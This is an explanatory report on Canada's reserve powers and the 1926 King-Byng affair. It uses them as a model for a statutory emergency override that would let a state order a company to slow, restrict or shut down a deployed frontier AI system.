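# Canada's reserve powers and the King-Byng affair as a model for an emergency override over frontier AI

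## What reserve powers are, and what an AI override would be

A reserve power is one that the Crown's representative may use without the advice of ministers or against it. In Canada that representative is the governor general, and the best-known use came in 1926, when Lord Byng refused Prime Minister Mackenzie King's request for an election. Scholars still argue over whether Byng was right, but most accept that the power exists and that a governor general should almost never use it.

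An emergency override over AI would be a legal authority to order a company to immediately slow, restrict or shut down a deployed AI system. The idea is no longer hypothetical, since a US order took two models made by the AI company Anthropic offline in June 2026. Could a state model such an authority on the reserve powers, so that it is available in law but hardly ever used and kept out of party politics? Reserve powers mostly concern who governs, while an AI override would concern what a company may run. The literatures on the two subjects are separate, and the comparison between them is this report's own.

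### The Crown, the prime minister and the House

Canada is a constitutional monarchy. "The Crown" means the sovereign as the legal source of executive authority, which the governor general exercises in the sovereign's name. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Canadian Parliamentary System*, the sovereign appoints the governor general on the prime minister's recommendation, usually for five years. In a 2012 collection of essays on the Canadian Crown, the political scientist David Smith stresses that the Constitution Act, 1867 vests executive authority directly in the monarch, so the executive does not owe its existence to legislation.

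In daily practice, the prime minister and cabinet govern through advice, which here means a minister's formal recommendation to the Crown. The governor general normally has to follow this advice, despite its name.

A prime minister's right to give advice comes from confidence, the support of a majority of the elected House of Commons. Canadians vote for a local member, not a prime minister. As the historian Messamore puts it in *The Crown and the Constitution*, they elect a House and the House determines the government. The House tests confidence when it votes on the budget, on the Speech from the Throne, which sets out the government's programme, or on a motion declaring that the government has lost confidence. It is not always clear which other votes count.

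Dissolution ends a Parliament and leads to a general election. Prorogation ends only a session, and the same members return later for a new one. The Senate of Canada's *Prorogation and Dissolution* describes both as acts of the Crown on the prime minister's advice, not decisions of Parliament.

Suppose a House has 100 seats (the real one has 343). Party A holds 45, party B 40 and party C 15. No party has the 51 needed for a majority, so A's leader heads a minority government that relies on C's votes. Six months after the election, C turns against the budget. B and C together have 55 votes, enough to defeat the government. Its leader can resign, advise the Governor General to dissolve Parliament for an election, or advise the Governor General to prorogue it. Prorogation ends the session, so unfinished business lapses and the vote that would defeat the government is delayed until the next session.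 The constitution requires Parliament to sit only once every twelve months, so the delay could be long.

The governor general ordinarily does what the prime minister advises. But in a newly elected House, the leader of another party may be able to govern with a third party's support. A dissolution or a long prorogation would then let the prime minister keep that House from deciding who governs. Most arguments about the reserve powers concern some version of this situation.

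### Which powers belong on the list

Writers disagree about which powers count as reserve powers. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Governor General of Canada* lists two established ones, the authority to refuse a dissolution and the right to appoint and dismiss a prime minister. Writers often add the refusal of a prorogation and the withholding of royal assent, though both are less well established.

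Appointing a prime minister is the least dramatic of these powers. Someone must always be in office to advise the Crown and answer to the House for what the Crown does, and the number of seats each party holds usually makes the choice clear. The most dramatic power is dismissal. No governor general of Canada has dismissed a prime minister, and the usual argument for keeping the power is that a leader might clearly lose an election and refuse to leave. In Australia, the governor-general did dismiss a prime minister in 1975. Gough Whitlam had a majority in the lower house but could not get his budget through the Senate. The governor-general replaced him with the opposition leader, who passed the budget bills and then asked for an election.

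There is much more precedent for refusing a dissolution. Russell's *Discretion and the Reserve Powers of the Crown* cites a 1943 count by the constitutional scholar Eugene Forsey, who found 51 refusals across British-style parliaments. Canada has no such history of refused prorogations. Prime ministers made contentious requests in 1873, 2008 and 2009, and the governor general granted all three. Nicholas MacDonald and James Bowden argued in 2011 that a governor general therefore has no discretion over prorogation while the prime minister holds the confidence of the House. Russell answered that the granted requests prove little, since the governors general and opposition leaders involved had believed there was a choice to make. Russell's argument is stronger, because consistently granting requests does not create a duty to grant them, and under MacDonald and Bowden's view a prime minister facing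 defeat could prorogue Parliament for most of a year.

Royal assent is the Crown's approval of a bill, the last step in making it law. The written constitution lets the governor general withhold assent, but no governor general ever has. Messamore treats the power to withhold it as lapsed, because the courts now judge whether a law exceeds the authority of those who passed it. In Messamore's view, the power to refuse advice to dissolve or prorogue Parliament survives for rare circumstances.

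### Why custom and not statute sets the limits

On paper the governor general's powers are enormous, but Patrick Monahan explains in *The Constitutional Role of the Governor General*, another chapter of the 2012 collection, that a democracy could not tolerate an appointed official using them at will. By constitutional convention, a prime minister who has the confidence of the House therefore controls them. Such conventions are rules of political practice that officials treat as binding but courts do not enforce. The constitutional lawyer Peter Hogg, quoted in the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Responsible Government* (2021), observed that the rules making the executive answerable to the House are almost entirely conventions and hardly appear in statutes or decided cases.

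The reserve powers descend from the royal prerogative, which Poole, in *Prerogative*, describes as executive power that needs no authorising legislation to have lawful effect. There is also a legal obstacle to limiting them by statute. In 2007 Parliament legislated for fixed election dates, but in 2008 the prime minister advised an early dissolution and the governor general granted it. When campaigners challenged the election, the Federal Court held that an ordinary statute could not interfere with the governor general's discretion to dissolve Parliament, and that doing so would take a constitutional amendment.

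Russell uses three questions from the British jurist Ivor Jennings to decide whether a convention exists: what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a good reason for the rule. One precedent may be enough to establish a convention if there is a good reason for it, but without a good reason even a long string of precedents may not be. Canada's Supreme Court used the same test in 1981.

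A vote in March 2010 illustrates the second question. The House of Commons resolved, by 139 to 134, that a prime minister should not advise a prorogation of more than seven days without the House's agreement. Government members voted against the motion. In Russell's view it created no convention, because the prime minister, one of the people it was meant to bind, had not accepted it. A state cannot enact a convention, so an AI override would have to begin as written law, though customs of restraint might develop around it later.

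The Library of Parliament's *Constitutional Conventions* doubts that disuse alone can cancel a written constitutional power. It cites 1990, when the courts upheld the appointment of eight extra senators under a section that nobody had used before. A dormant power is one that is legally available but normally unused.

### What a stop order would do to a deployed model

A frontier AI deployment makes one of the most capable AI models of its time available to users. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. The company that trained the model loads copies of the weights onto computers in data centres. People use the model through an app, or through a programming interface that lets other businesses build it into their own products.

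One use of an emergency override is a stop order against a named system. The mildest order would slow the system, e.g. by capping the number of requests the company may serve. A restriction would go further by removing an ability, such as running code unattended, or by cutting off a class of users. A full shutdown would end all service to customers.

Even a full shutdown leaves the weights intact, so the company can restore the service when the order ends. Staff can keep using the model internally unless the order also covers that. If the company has published the weights, an order against it doesn't affect copies on other people's machines. A hospital or software firm that relies on the model loses access at the same time as everyone else, even though it did nothing wrong.

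A stop order looks more like dismissing a prime minister than refusing a dissolution, the most familiar reserve power. Refusing a dissolution blocks a change and leaves the existing Parliament sitting, while a stop order interrupts something already running. No governor general of Canada has dismissed a prime minister.

Any statute creating the override would have to specify what facts someone must find before a stop order is lawful (the trigger) and which person or body may issue one (the holder). Loose drafting would be risky. Poole argues that modern constitutions have mostly brought the prerogative under control by treating it as derived, enumerated and limited power, but warns that governments can regain their old latitude by drawing "pseudo prerogatives" from vaguely worded grants of authority. A law allowing a minister to stop any AI system "in the public interest" could plausibly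 create one.

### Five features to test

The case for borrowing from the reserve powers rests on five features: they are rarely used, their limits are known, their holder is non-partisan, using them returns the decision to someone accountable, and misuse has political consequences. Each is partly an idealisation of how the powers work in Canada.

How rare refusals are depends on which ones are counted. The Centre for Constitutional Studies treats 1926 as the last time a governor general refused a prime minister's advice. Andrew Heard, in *The Reserve Powers of the Crown*, also from the 2012 collection, finds at least four refusals between 1972 and 2010, mostly by the governor general's provincial counterparts. Only one of the four concerned a dissolution, and another was about where to hold a swearing-in ceremony. Major refusals are rare, partly for a reason outside the Crown's control. A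 1985 letter to *The Times*, which Smith reproduces, argued that British monarchs had not had to refuse a dissolution for over a century because ministers took care never to put them in that position. An AI override would likewise stay rare only if companies seldom deployed anything that called for it.

Known limits is the weakest of the five. Russell would allow a refusal "only when doing so is necessary to protect parliamentary democracy", and the Australian constitutional scholar Anne Twomey adds that the rule of law may justify dismissing a prime minister who persists in serious breaches, though the courts' role in deciding legality often weakens that justification. These statements give the power's purpose without specifying when it can be used, and Russell concedes that conventions are imprecise by nature. Davidson (2025), in *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers*, argues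 from the Australian case that this vagueness feeds controversy, speculation and even crisis, and can damage the governor-general's authority. Prime ministers have worked under this uncertainty, but a company deciding whether to release a model would need limits it could check its plans against.

The governor general is appointed on a prime minister's recommendation, so neutrality has to come from conduct in office rather than from how the person was selected. That neutrality has come under strain, and Smith thought the disputes of 2008 to 2010 had begun to link the office with party politics in the public mind. Governor General Michaëlle Jean also had expert advice when she considered the prorogation request of December 2008. The meeting lasted more than two hours, and she consulted Hogg, her constitutional adviser, separately. The holder of an AI override would need advice at similar speed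 on a technical question, quite possibly when much of the evidence belonged to the company concerned.

Handing the decision back is, to my mind, the most attractive part of the model.

Monahan compares the governor general to a referee, who should let the players settle the result under rules agreed beforehand, and advises favouring whatever process makes accountable politicians resolve the doubt themselves. A new prime minister must face the House, and an election goes to the voters. Scholars disagree about whether a prime minister must resign when the governor general refuses their advice. The Centre for Constitutional Studies states that resignation is required, which would bring in a successor to answer for the refusal. Heard calls it a tradition, not a necessity, and notes that none of the leaders in the modern cases seems to have considered it. No House of Commons stands ready to take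 the matter over after a stop order, so a statute would have to name a body to do so and give it a deadline.

Courts do not enforce conventions, so enforcement depends largely on the political damage that follows a breach. Monahan expects that open conflict between a governor general and a prime minister would cause a constitutional crisis, with unpredictable harm to the governor general's office. Prime ministers can also suffer politically, and Russell predicted that public anger over the prorogation of December 2009 would restrain later use of prorogation. But this deterrent requires a public that can recognise misuse. Smith reports that an Ipsos Reid poll during the 2008 crisis found that 51 per cent of Canadians believed voters elect the prime minister directly. The public would find it even harder to judge the grounds for a stop order, particularly if the government kept the evidence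 secret.

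## The 1926 dispute between King and Byng

Lord Byng refused Mackenzie King's request for an election in June 1926, but Canadians voted within three months anyway, and King campaigned partly on the refusal. The affair is therefore a rare test of the idea that political consequences keep a reserve power in check.

King, a Liberal, had been prime minister since 1921, and Arthur Meighen led the Conservatives. Byng was a British general who had commanded the Canadian Corps when it took Vimy Ridge in 1917, and he owed his post as governor general to London. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Byng, Julian Hedworth George, 1st Viscount Byng*, in 1921 Meighen's government did not want another soldier and accepted Byng only after its preferred candidate turned the job down. King and Byng got on well for four years. They even agreed about Britain, since Byng declined to act as the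 British government's agent in Ottawa and thought London should send a diplomat instead.

### An election without a majority

The election of 29 October 1925 gave the Conservatives 116 seats, the Liberals 99 and the Progressives, a farmers' party, 24. These figures come from the Dictionary's entry on Byng, and other counts differ by one or two seats per party. The House had 245 seats, so a majority was 123. The Conservatives were seven short, while the Liberals and Progressives together had exactly 123. A few Labour and independent members held the remaining seats. King and eight of his ministers lost their seats.

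A prime minister whose party comes second in an election does not automatically lose office. King told Byng that he would stay on and let the new House decide. In *Unintended Consequences*, a study based on King's diaries, Harnish argues that King broke convention by not advising Byng to send for Meighen. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Elections of 1925 and 1926* treats meeting the House as King's right. That view fits better with a system where the House decides who governs.

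Byng thought King should resign but accepted the plan. By Byng's account, he did so on the condition that King not ask for a dissolution until Meighen had had a chance to show whether he could govern. Byng believed that King had agreed, but King later publicly denied any agreement.

The best evidence on Byng's side comes from letters to his friend Arthur Currie, who had succeeded him in command of the Canadian Corps. In *The King-Byng Episode*, Hyatt quotes a letter from April 1927 in which Byng wrote that King had lied about the agreement. When Byng reminded him of it in 1926, King had supposedly replied that the time for what they said "last November" was over and that a new situation had arisen. Hyatt concludes that the letters prove there was an agreement. That is too strong, because they give only Byng's version, written to a sympathetic friend after the quarrel, but they do make a flat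 denial harder to believe.

King's diary suggests that both men could have been partly sincere. King wrote that Byng told him in June 1926 that they had agreed to let the House decide who should lead. King answered that the House had done so in January, when Meighen tried to win its support and failed. King took that vote to have been Meighen's chance, while Byng meant a chance to hold office. Nobody had written the condition down, and the constitutional scholar Eugene Forsey, whom Hyatt quotes, thought that constitutionally the promise "doesn't matter a button".

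### The customs scandal and the censure votes

The House met on 7 January 1926, and King watched from the gallery until he won a by-election in Saskatchewan in February. In the vote on the government's right to office, Harnish counts 19 Progressives siding with the Liberals and five with the Conservatives. King kept most of the Progressives on his side through the spring with tax cuts and other concessions, and he won over the two Labour members with a bill for old-age pensions.

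A scandal then emerged in the Department of Customs and Excise, where officers had been helping smugglers bring goods in from the United States. A business group, the Commercial Protective Association, had taken evidence to King early in 1925 and demanded the dismissal of a senior officer in Montreal. King agreed that the man had to go, but waited until after the election because he feared that exposure would damage the party. He also moved the minister responsible, Jacques Bureau, to the Senate. The association eventually gave its evidence to the Conservatives, and in February 1926 one of them, Harry Stevens, persuaded the House to set up a committee of inquiry.

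The committee's June report found widespread fraud but did not specifically blame the government, so Stevens moved an amendment to censure it. The House would have treated this formal condemnation as a loss of confidence. J. S. Woodsworth, a Labour member, proposed removing the censure and sending the matter to a royal commission, an independent public inquiry. The government supported his proposal, but the House voted it down on 25 June.

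William Fansher, a Progressive, then proposed an amendment that combined the royal commission with the censure. The Speaker ruled it out of order, but the House overruled him and then defeated a motion to adjourn. King finally won an adjournment after saying he would accept Fansher's amendment. His government had by then lost three votes, none on the censure itself. When King went to see Byng the next day, he had very probably lost the confidence of the House, though not yet formally.

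### The request and the refusal

The fullest record of the meeting on Saturday 26 June is King's diary. King told Byng that his majority of one was too small to carry on with, and that nobody else in the House could carry on either. He warned that if Byng refused him an election and then granted one to somebody else, the decision would become an issue in the campaign and harm both Byng and the Crown. King added that he was not yet asking for a dissolution but might do so soon.

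Byng gave three reasons for refusing. Meighen had been entitled to govern after the 1925 election and King had kept him out. The two of them had agreed to let the House decide, and it had now decided against King. Byng also thought the country had turned against the government. The last reason is the weakest, because an appointed official cannot reliably know what the country thinks and an election would have shown this.

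They also argued about precedent. King pointed out that no sovereign or governor general had refused a dissolution in a hundred years. Byng accepted this, but replied that no prime minister had ever sought one to avoid a vote of censure. When Byng pressed him to recommend Meighen, King said that it was not for the Crown to choose between parties and that Byng "was not an umpire". This is nearly the opposite of Monahan's view, which compares the governor general to a referee.

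On Monday 28 June, King brought Byng the formal document to dissolve Parliament. Byng refused to sign it, and King resigned immediately. He declined to advise Byng on a successor. He then told a startled House that there was no government and that he could speak only as an ordinary member.

Byng put his reasons in writing the next day. *King's Position on Constitutional Authority of Prime Minister* (1926), a collection of the letters, includes Byng's reply to King, which reduced the quarrel to whether Meighen could govern. King believed Meighen could not, so the people should decide. Canadians had voted only eight months earlier, and Byng answered that Meighen had not had the chance to try and that "all reasonable expedients should be tried" before another election.

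On 30 June Byng explained himself rather differently to Leo Amery, the British minister responsible for the dominions, Britain's self-governing countries overseas. He wrote that a governor general had an absolute right to grant or refuse a dissolution. Refusing was "a very dangerous decision", and nine times out of ten a governor general should follow the prime minister's advice. But he should act on his own view of the country's interests if he thought the advice "wrong and unfair, and not for the welfare of the people".

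The letters to King and Amery contain different tests. The test in the letter to King depends on whether another leader could govern with the existing House, which others could check within days. The one in the letter to Amery would let a governor general refuse almost anything he disliked. An AI override could have the same ambiguity if its holder announced a narrow ground for a stop order while privately relying on a much wider one.

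### Why Byng would not ask London

King had repeatedly urged Byng to cable Amery for an opinion before deciding, and in his resignation letter he offered to let Byng hold the resignation while he waited for a reply. The request was odd because King had spent years insisting that Britain should not supervise Canada, as Byng reminded him.

Byng told Amery that he had "flatly refused" to ask London for help. He said that London did not know Canadian conditions as well as he did, and that asking might make Canadians feel that the British government was taking part in their politics. He also said that he alone was responsible for the decision, and that if he acted foolishly, the damage would fall on him and not on relations between the two countries.

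The British government approved of Byng's refusal, but only after he had made it. Amery telegraphed on 1 July, according to Harnish, to praise Byng for keeping London out of a Canadian matter. In a letter of 3 July, Amery called King's suggestion "preposterous" and wrote that King should have been the last person to invoke an outside authority in his own interest.

King's aim is unclear. He would have got his election if Britain had advised Byng to grant the dissolution, and he could have campaigned against real British interference if it had advised Byng to refuse. Harnish's reading of King's diaries makes it less likely that he planned the whole crisis, as many earlier historians thought. King wrote of his relief at the prospect of leaving office, and on 27 June he described what he took to be his last drive in a government car as prime minister.

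### Meighen's acting ministers

A governor general who refuses a dissolution needs someone willing to form a government. Byng sent for Meighen on the afternoon of 28 June and suggested that he consider Byng's position as well as the offer. Meighen later wrote that a refusal would have looked like a rebuke to Byng. He had also been saying for months that he was ready to govern, and his party would have been furious if he had declined. He consulted Robert Borden, a former Conservative prime minister, and accepted shortly before midnight.

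Meighen immediately faced a rule, since abolished, that required any member of the House who took a paid ministerial post to give up the seat and win it back in a by-election. Other parties usually let new ministers return unopposed, but the by-elections still took time. Appointing a normal cabinet would have removed a dozen or so Conservatives from a House where a handful of votes could decide the outcome.

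Meighen could not avoid the rule himself and lost his seat when he became prime minister. He made his colleagues acting ministers, who ran departments without formally taking office or drawing a minister's pay. Library and Archives Canada's *Thirteenth Ministry* lists only six men for all the departments except external affairs, which Meighen kept. Stevens alone was responsible for customs, agriculture, the interior, mines, Indian affairs and trade. None of the six took a ministerial oath, although by custom they could exercise full ministerial powers.

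The new government survived its first votes, including the one that finally censured King's government. But it had lost its best debater, Meighen, who had to watch from the gallery. The Liberals then argued that if the acting ministers were legally running departments, they should have given up their seats, and if they were not, they had no right to govern.

James Robb, who had been King's finance minister, put the argument into a motion. The House passed it by 95 votes to 94 at about two in the morning on 2 July, so Meighen's government lost the confidence of the House after three days. Library and Archives Canada dates the defeat to 1 July, when the sitting began. Fourteen Progressives voted for the motion, including some who had voted to censure King's government earlier in the week. Fansher, the author of the censure amendment that King tried to escape, voted with Meighen's side.

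Thomas Bird, a Progressive, cast one of the 95 votes despite being paired with Donald Kennedy, who was absent. In a pair, two members on opposite sides agree that neither will vote while one is away. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's entry on Meighen says only that Bird broke the agreement, whereas Harnish treats his vote as a mistake amid shifting alliances that came to light too late to correct. Without Bird's vote, the Speaker, a Liberal, would have had to break a tie, so the government might well have fallen anyway.

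Forsey later concluded that the acting ministry was legal, and the Dictionary's entry on Meighen calls it "legal, though unusual". Its legality did not help Meighen, because only the opinion of House members mattered that night. In 1931 a Conservative government abolished the by-elections that had caused the problem. Byng's refusal had depended on a workable alternative government, and the by-election rule, which was unrelated to the reserve powers, had made one very hard to form. Whoever took over responsibility after a stop order could face similar obstacles, which is a reason to look for them before anyone needs the power.

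Meighen now asked for a dissolution, and Byng granted it. King had expected to be called back to office. On 26 June he had asked whether Byng would hold Meighen to the same restriction if the House rejected him too. Byng would not commit himself but said King could trust him to take the point into account, which King took as a promise. According to Harnish, Byng reasoned that the House had censured King's government, so King no longer had its confidence and could not return. This reasoning was coherent, but in less than a week a British governor general had refused an election to a Liberal prime minister and granted one to a Conservative.

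### From a censure vote to imperial interference

King immediately saw the argument this gave him. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, he wrote in his diary for 2 July that he could hardly believe Byng "would deliver himself so completely into my hands".

When King requested an election on 26 June, his government was about to lose a vote over corruption. Once Byng had granted Meighen an election, King could leave out the censure and say that a governor general from Britain had denied Canada's prime minister an election, installed the other party's leader and then given that leader the same election. King compared this to how London governed a Crown colony. He also accused Meighen of governing illegally and of behaving like a dictator, since Meighen was at first the only minister to have formally taken office.

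Byng was popular, so King said little against him directly and attacked Meighen instead, leaving listeners to infer the governor general's part. Others were blunter. *The Significance of the Results of the Elections in Canada* (Smith, 1926), an article for the Communist press, quotes a warning from Henri Bourassa, an independent member from Quebec. Bourassa said that if Canadians let a governor general grant or refuse dissolution as he liked, they would wake up to find Downing Street judging their politics.

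The charge of British interference was false. London had not told Byng how to act, and King was the one who asked for its opinion. But the charge was plausible because the British government had put Byng forward, and a governor general's traditional duties still included representing it. King's resignation letter refers to the British government as the one from which Byng had come "under instructions". Voters could object to this arrangement without believing that London had sent Byng secret orders.

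Byng's position prevented him from replying during the campaign. He stayed silent afterwards, telling Currie in 1927 that the Conservatives would only have used a public statement for political gain. He also doubted that they were fit to govern, which suggests he was not partisan. But he had not stayed entirely out of party politics after the refusal. According to Harnish, he had asked Robert Forke, the Progressive leader, to support the Conservatives, and Forke resigned the leadership the same day.

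An AI regulator would be open to the same attack if it stopped one company's model and soon afterwards allowed a rival's. Even if differences between the models justified the two decisions, the blocked company's complaint would be easier to explain than the regulator's reasons.

### Did the voters condemn Byng?

Canadians voted on 14 September 1926. The Liberals rose from 99 seats to 116, and the Conservatives fell from 116 to 91. About ten Liberal-Progressives, who had run in alliance with the Liberals, gave King a working majority. Totals for the Liberal side range from 116 to 128, largely depending on how many of these allies a source includes. Meighen lost his seat again and soon gave up the leadership. Many people read the result as the public's verdict on Byng.

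The votes do not support that reading very well. The Conservatives won 45.35 per cent and the Liberals 42.90 per cent, a Conservative lead of about 80,000 votes. The Conservative share had fallen by less than one percentage point since 1925. The comparison is a little unfair to the Liberals, who left 29 more seats uncontested than the Conservatives did, often to help an ally. But even adding the Liberal-Progressive vote brings the Liberal share only to 44.84 per cent.

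The Conservatives lost their seats mainly in two provinces.

| Province | Conservative vote, 1925 | Conservative vote, 1926 | Seats, 1925 | Seats, 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | 41.3% | 39.7% | 7 | 0 |
| Ontario | 56.3% | 54.9% | 68 | 53 |
| Quebec | 34.2% | 34.0% | 4 | 4 |

In Manitoba the Conservatives kept nearly all their vote but lost every seat, because Liberals and Progressives had stopped running against each other in many ridings. A Conservative with 40 per cent of the vote can win against two opponents who split the rest, but not against one. The Manitoba Historical Society's *Events in Manitoba History* lists several of these two-candidate races. In Brandon, Forke, now a Liberal-Progressive, beat the only other candidate, a Conservative, by 8,267 votes to 7,101.

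The Conservative vote hardly moved in Quebec, where an appeal against British interference should have worked best because resentment of wartime conscription was strongest there. The Liberals already held 59 of the province's 65 seats and had little left to gain, but public anger at Byng might at least have shifted the vote shares further.

Most accounts give other reasons for the result. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *King, William Lyon Mackenzie* regards King's five years of work to win back the farmers as decisive. The tariff also mattered, because Meighen wanted high import duties and prairie farmers did not. Robb's last budget had cut taxes and shown a surplus. The Spectator (1926) blamed Meighen's speech in Hamilton the previous November, in which he promised that voters would have a say before Canada joined another imperial war. The promise annoyed supporters loyal to the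 Empire and won him nothing in French-speaking Quebec.

Currie was consoling a friend when he told Byng that the constitutional issue had "cut no ice", so his opinion should not count for much. Sharp (1927), in *The Canadian Election of 1926*, had less reason to be kind and still wrote that the campaign centred on the constitutional crisis "on the surface at least". There were no opinion polls to settle the matter.

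The constitutional issue still mattered. The Liberals went into the campaign under censure for corruption, and according to the Dictionary's entry on King, the constitutional argument distracted voters from the scandal. It may also have strengthened the alliance, since the fight over Meighen's acting ministers had pushed many Progressives back towards the Liberals. In a contest this close, either effect could have been worth several seats. King used Byng's refusal well, but the election result is poor evidence that most voters condemned it.

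The penalties also had little to do with who was at fault. King had tried to escape a censure, yet he became prime minister with a majority. Meighen, who had agreed to help Byng, lost his seat and the leadership of his party. Byng was due to leave in 1926 anyway, and he became a viscount after returning to England. Most later writers think he was constitutionally right. An election result also depends on tariffs, taxes and party alliances, so it cannot reliably show whether an official used a power properly. An emergency override would need a more direct way to judge that.

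### The Imperial Conference

The leaders of Britain and the dominions met in London within weeks of King's return to office. Their conference produced the Balfour Declaration of 1926, which described Britain and the dominions as autonomous communities, "equal in status" and united by allegiance to the Crown. The British Parliament gave this status legal force in 1931 through the Statute of Westminster.

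James Hertzog, the prime minister of South Africa, pushed for the declaration and threatened to take his country out of the Commonwealth without one. King had not gone to London to demand it, and the Dictionary's entry on him describes him as a mediator who could have accepted an undefined relationship. Harnish gives the Canadian dispute more weight and says that King and Hertzog both used it to press Britain for changes. The dispute probably mattered most for the passage on governors general, which directly addressed the grievance King had campaigned on.

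The Imperial Conference (1926) recognised the governor general of a dominion as the representative of the Crown, with essentially the same position in public affairs as the king had in Britain. He was no longer the representative or agent of the British government. Byng had already been trying to work on that basis, but it now applied to whoever held the office.

The conference also recognised each dominion government's right to advise the Crown on its own affairs. According to Founding Docs, an Australian government archive, Australia's prime minister, James Scullin, used this principle in 1930 to recommend Isaac Isaacs as governor-general. Previously, British ministers would have advised the king on the appointment. The change answered the complaint that London chose the governor-general, but it also helped create Canada's current problem, which is that a governor general who may have to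 refuse a prime minister is appointed on a prime minister's advice.

The conference did not settle when a governor general may refuse. On 25 November a member of the British House of Commons asked Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin whether the new position would affect a governor's right to withhold assent from a dominion's bills. Baldwin answered that the report had not dealt with this aspect of the office (Hansard, 1926). The conference gave the governor general the same position as the king, but people disagreed about whether the king could refuse a dissolution, so that question also stayed open. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *King-Byng Affair* states that Canadian governors general would from then on always follow the prime minister's advice. That roughly describes what happened in Ottawa afterwards, but the conference did not require it.

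## When a governor general may refuse

The phrase "King-Byng convention" can mean either that a governor general always grants an election when the prime minister asks for one, or that a governor general may refuse if another leader can govern. The confusion is understandable because Byng refused King an election and then, within five days, granted one to Meighen. Some writers defend both decisions, some attack both, and others defend only the first.

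### King's argument against an umpire

King's argument was stronger than his circumstances suggested. Voters can punish a prime minister who calls a needless election, but they cannot remove a governor general who chooses badly between the parties. According to Harnish, King told Byng that he had to accept the prime minister's advice "or take the consequences".

The consequences King had in mind were partly constitutional. Someone in the House has to answer for whatever the Crown does, so a governor general who rejects one prime minister's advice needs another who will defend the rejection. The Australian judge H. V. Evatt, in *The King and His Dominion Governors* (1936), quotes a campaign speech of July 1926 in which King accepted that a governor general "might find subsequent justification" for a refusal if another party's leader took responsibility for it and then showed that he could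 carry on with a majority.

Forsey, in *Mr. King and Parliamentary Government* (1951), counts three occasions during the crisis when King said that a refusal could be justified. King also said that if Meighen lost in the House and would not resign, Byng should dismiss him, and King would take responsibility for the dismissal. Forsey, though a severe critic of King, concluded that King had never thought of the Crown as a "rubber stamp". Harnish, working from the diaries, believes that King thought until his death that Byng had no right to refuse him, which is a less moderate position than the one King took in public.

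Under King's public position, whether a refusal is proper depends on subsequent events, so nobody can tell on the day. By that rule, Byng's refusal became improper when Meighen lost by one vote, but it would have been proper if Meighen had survived the session.

The Canadian political scientist Robert MacGregor Dawson proposed a simpler rule in the autumn of 1926, which Parliamentum's *Dawson and Forsey Clash on the Prorogation of 2008* (2012) quotes. Dawson agreed that King had given bad advice, and thought Byng had every right to object and warn him. But if King persisted, Byng "should have shrugged his shoulders and granted the dissolution", because only the prime minister could judge whether the advice was good.

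The best defence of such a rule came ten years earlier from Arthur Berriedale Keith, a British authority on the constitutions of the Empire. He argued that the right penalty for ministers who broke the rules was "punishment by the electorate", and that a governor should not have to make up for their lack of political conscience. This is persuasive if one election settles the matter, but less so if a prime minister dislikes the result and asks for another. H. H. Asquith, a former British prime minister, said in 1923 that the Crown did not have to put the country through a series of general elections while other ministers were willing to try governing.

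Keith eventually accepted an exception of this kind. According to Evatt, who traces Keith's changes of mind from 1916 onwards, Keith conceded in 1927 that the sovereign could refuse a second dissolution to a prime minister who had obtained one and lost the election. This is awkwardly close to King's case, since he had called the 1925 election and finished second.

### Forsey and the pending censure

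Forsey made the fullest case for Byng in a 1943 book on the royal power of dissolution. King asked for an election when the House was about to vote on a censure, and Forsey compared his request to a prisoner dismissing the jury that was trying him. C. H. Cahan, a Conservative lawyer, had argued much the same in the House in 1927, denying that a ministry could dissolve "the court before which it is being tried".

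In a passage that NUPGE, a federation of Canadian unions, has republished, Forsey called it sensible that a government could appeal from Parliament to the people through an early election when the public interest required it. A prime minister could also abuse that power, and Forsey saw the reserve power as the protection against abuse.

Byng's refusal achieved one thing Forsey wanted, which was a House vote on the censure. The House passed it on 29 June by a majority of ten, according to Russell. If Byng had signed King's document the day before, that vote would not have taken place.

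But an election would have let the whole electorate judge King. One could object that voters decide many questions at once and can easily overlook a scandal. They may well have overlooked the customs scandal in 1926, but largely because Byng's refusal, which ensured that the House could give its verdict on the scandal, also gave King another issue to campaign on.

A second difficulty is that if a pending censure motion were enough to block an election, any opposition could block one by proposing a censure. Forsey's rule therefore also requires that an alternative government be available. Otherwise, the country could be left with ministers who can neither govern nor call an election.

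King could have separated the two issues by letting the House vote before asking for an election. The comparison with the jury would not have applied then, and Byng would have had to decide only whether Meighen could govern. Byng told his friend Currie that he had begged King not to force a controversial decision on him and had offered "two ways out of it". Hyatt found no record of what they were.

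### Whether Byng should have recalled King

Evatt thought the first refusal was defensible because the parties' standing was unclear and Meighen had more direct followers than King. But he could not defend Byng's later decision to grant Meighen an election.

Evatt argued that a prime minister who takes office because the governor general refused his predecessor an election takes responsibility for that refusal. Meighen was therefore committed to the view that Canada did not need an election, yet within three sitting days he was advising one. To Evatt, this showed that King's original advice had been sound. He concluded that Byng should have refused Meighen, reappointed King without conditions, and waited for King to repeat his request.

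Michael Hardie Boys, governor-general of New Zealand in the late 1990s, came to the same conclusion about the second decision. In his speech *Public Law Class at College House*, he said Byng had made two mistakes. Byng should have granted King's request, because he had not obtained proper evidence that the third party was reliable. Having refused it, he should have brought King back before dissolving Parliament, because people think a sitting prime minister has an advantage in an election. The speech contains some factual errors, including a claim that Britain recalled Byng, but the argument does not depend on them.

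Byng answered that King could not return because the House had censured his government. The same objection applied to Meighen, whom the House had just defeated. Whichever man Byng chose would hold office only until the election. Evatt's argument is stronger, because recalling King would have done little harm and would have removed his most effective complaint.

Evatt also wrote that "it is often impossible to tell whether the conventions are being obeyed", because nobody can say for certain what they are. No tribunal could declare the rule, and there was no penalty for breaking it. He wanted legislatures to enact rules on appointing and dismissing ministers and on dissolving Parliament, and to specify what a court could order if a governor or minister broke them. He thought letting a tribunal decide such questions would be no harder than letting an international court decide questions of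 international law, which he considered similar in many respects.

K. H. Bailey, the law professor who introduced Evatt's book, largely agreed but warned that a constitution also needs emergency powers that are "not over-rigidly defined". A further obstacle in Canada is that an ordinary statute cannot limit the governor general's discretion. An AI override would not face that obstacle, because it would be a statute from the start. Bailey's warning would still apply to its drafters, who would have to decide how much to define.

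### Must a governor general always follow the advice?

Ivor Jennings's test for a convention, with its three questions about precedent, belief and reason, works for dissolution as well as prorogation. Here, it can be used to test whether a governor general must always grant an election when a prime minister advises one.

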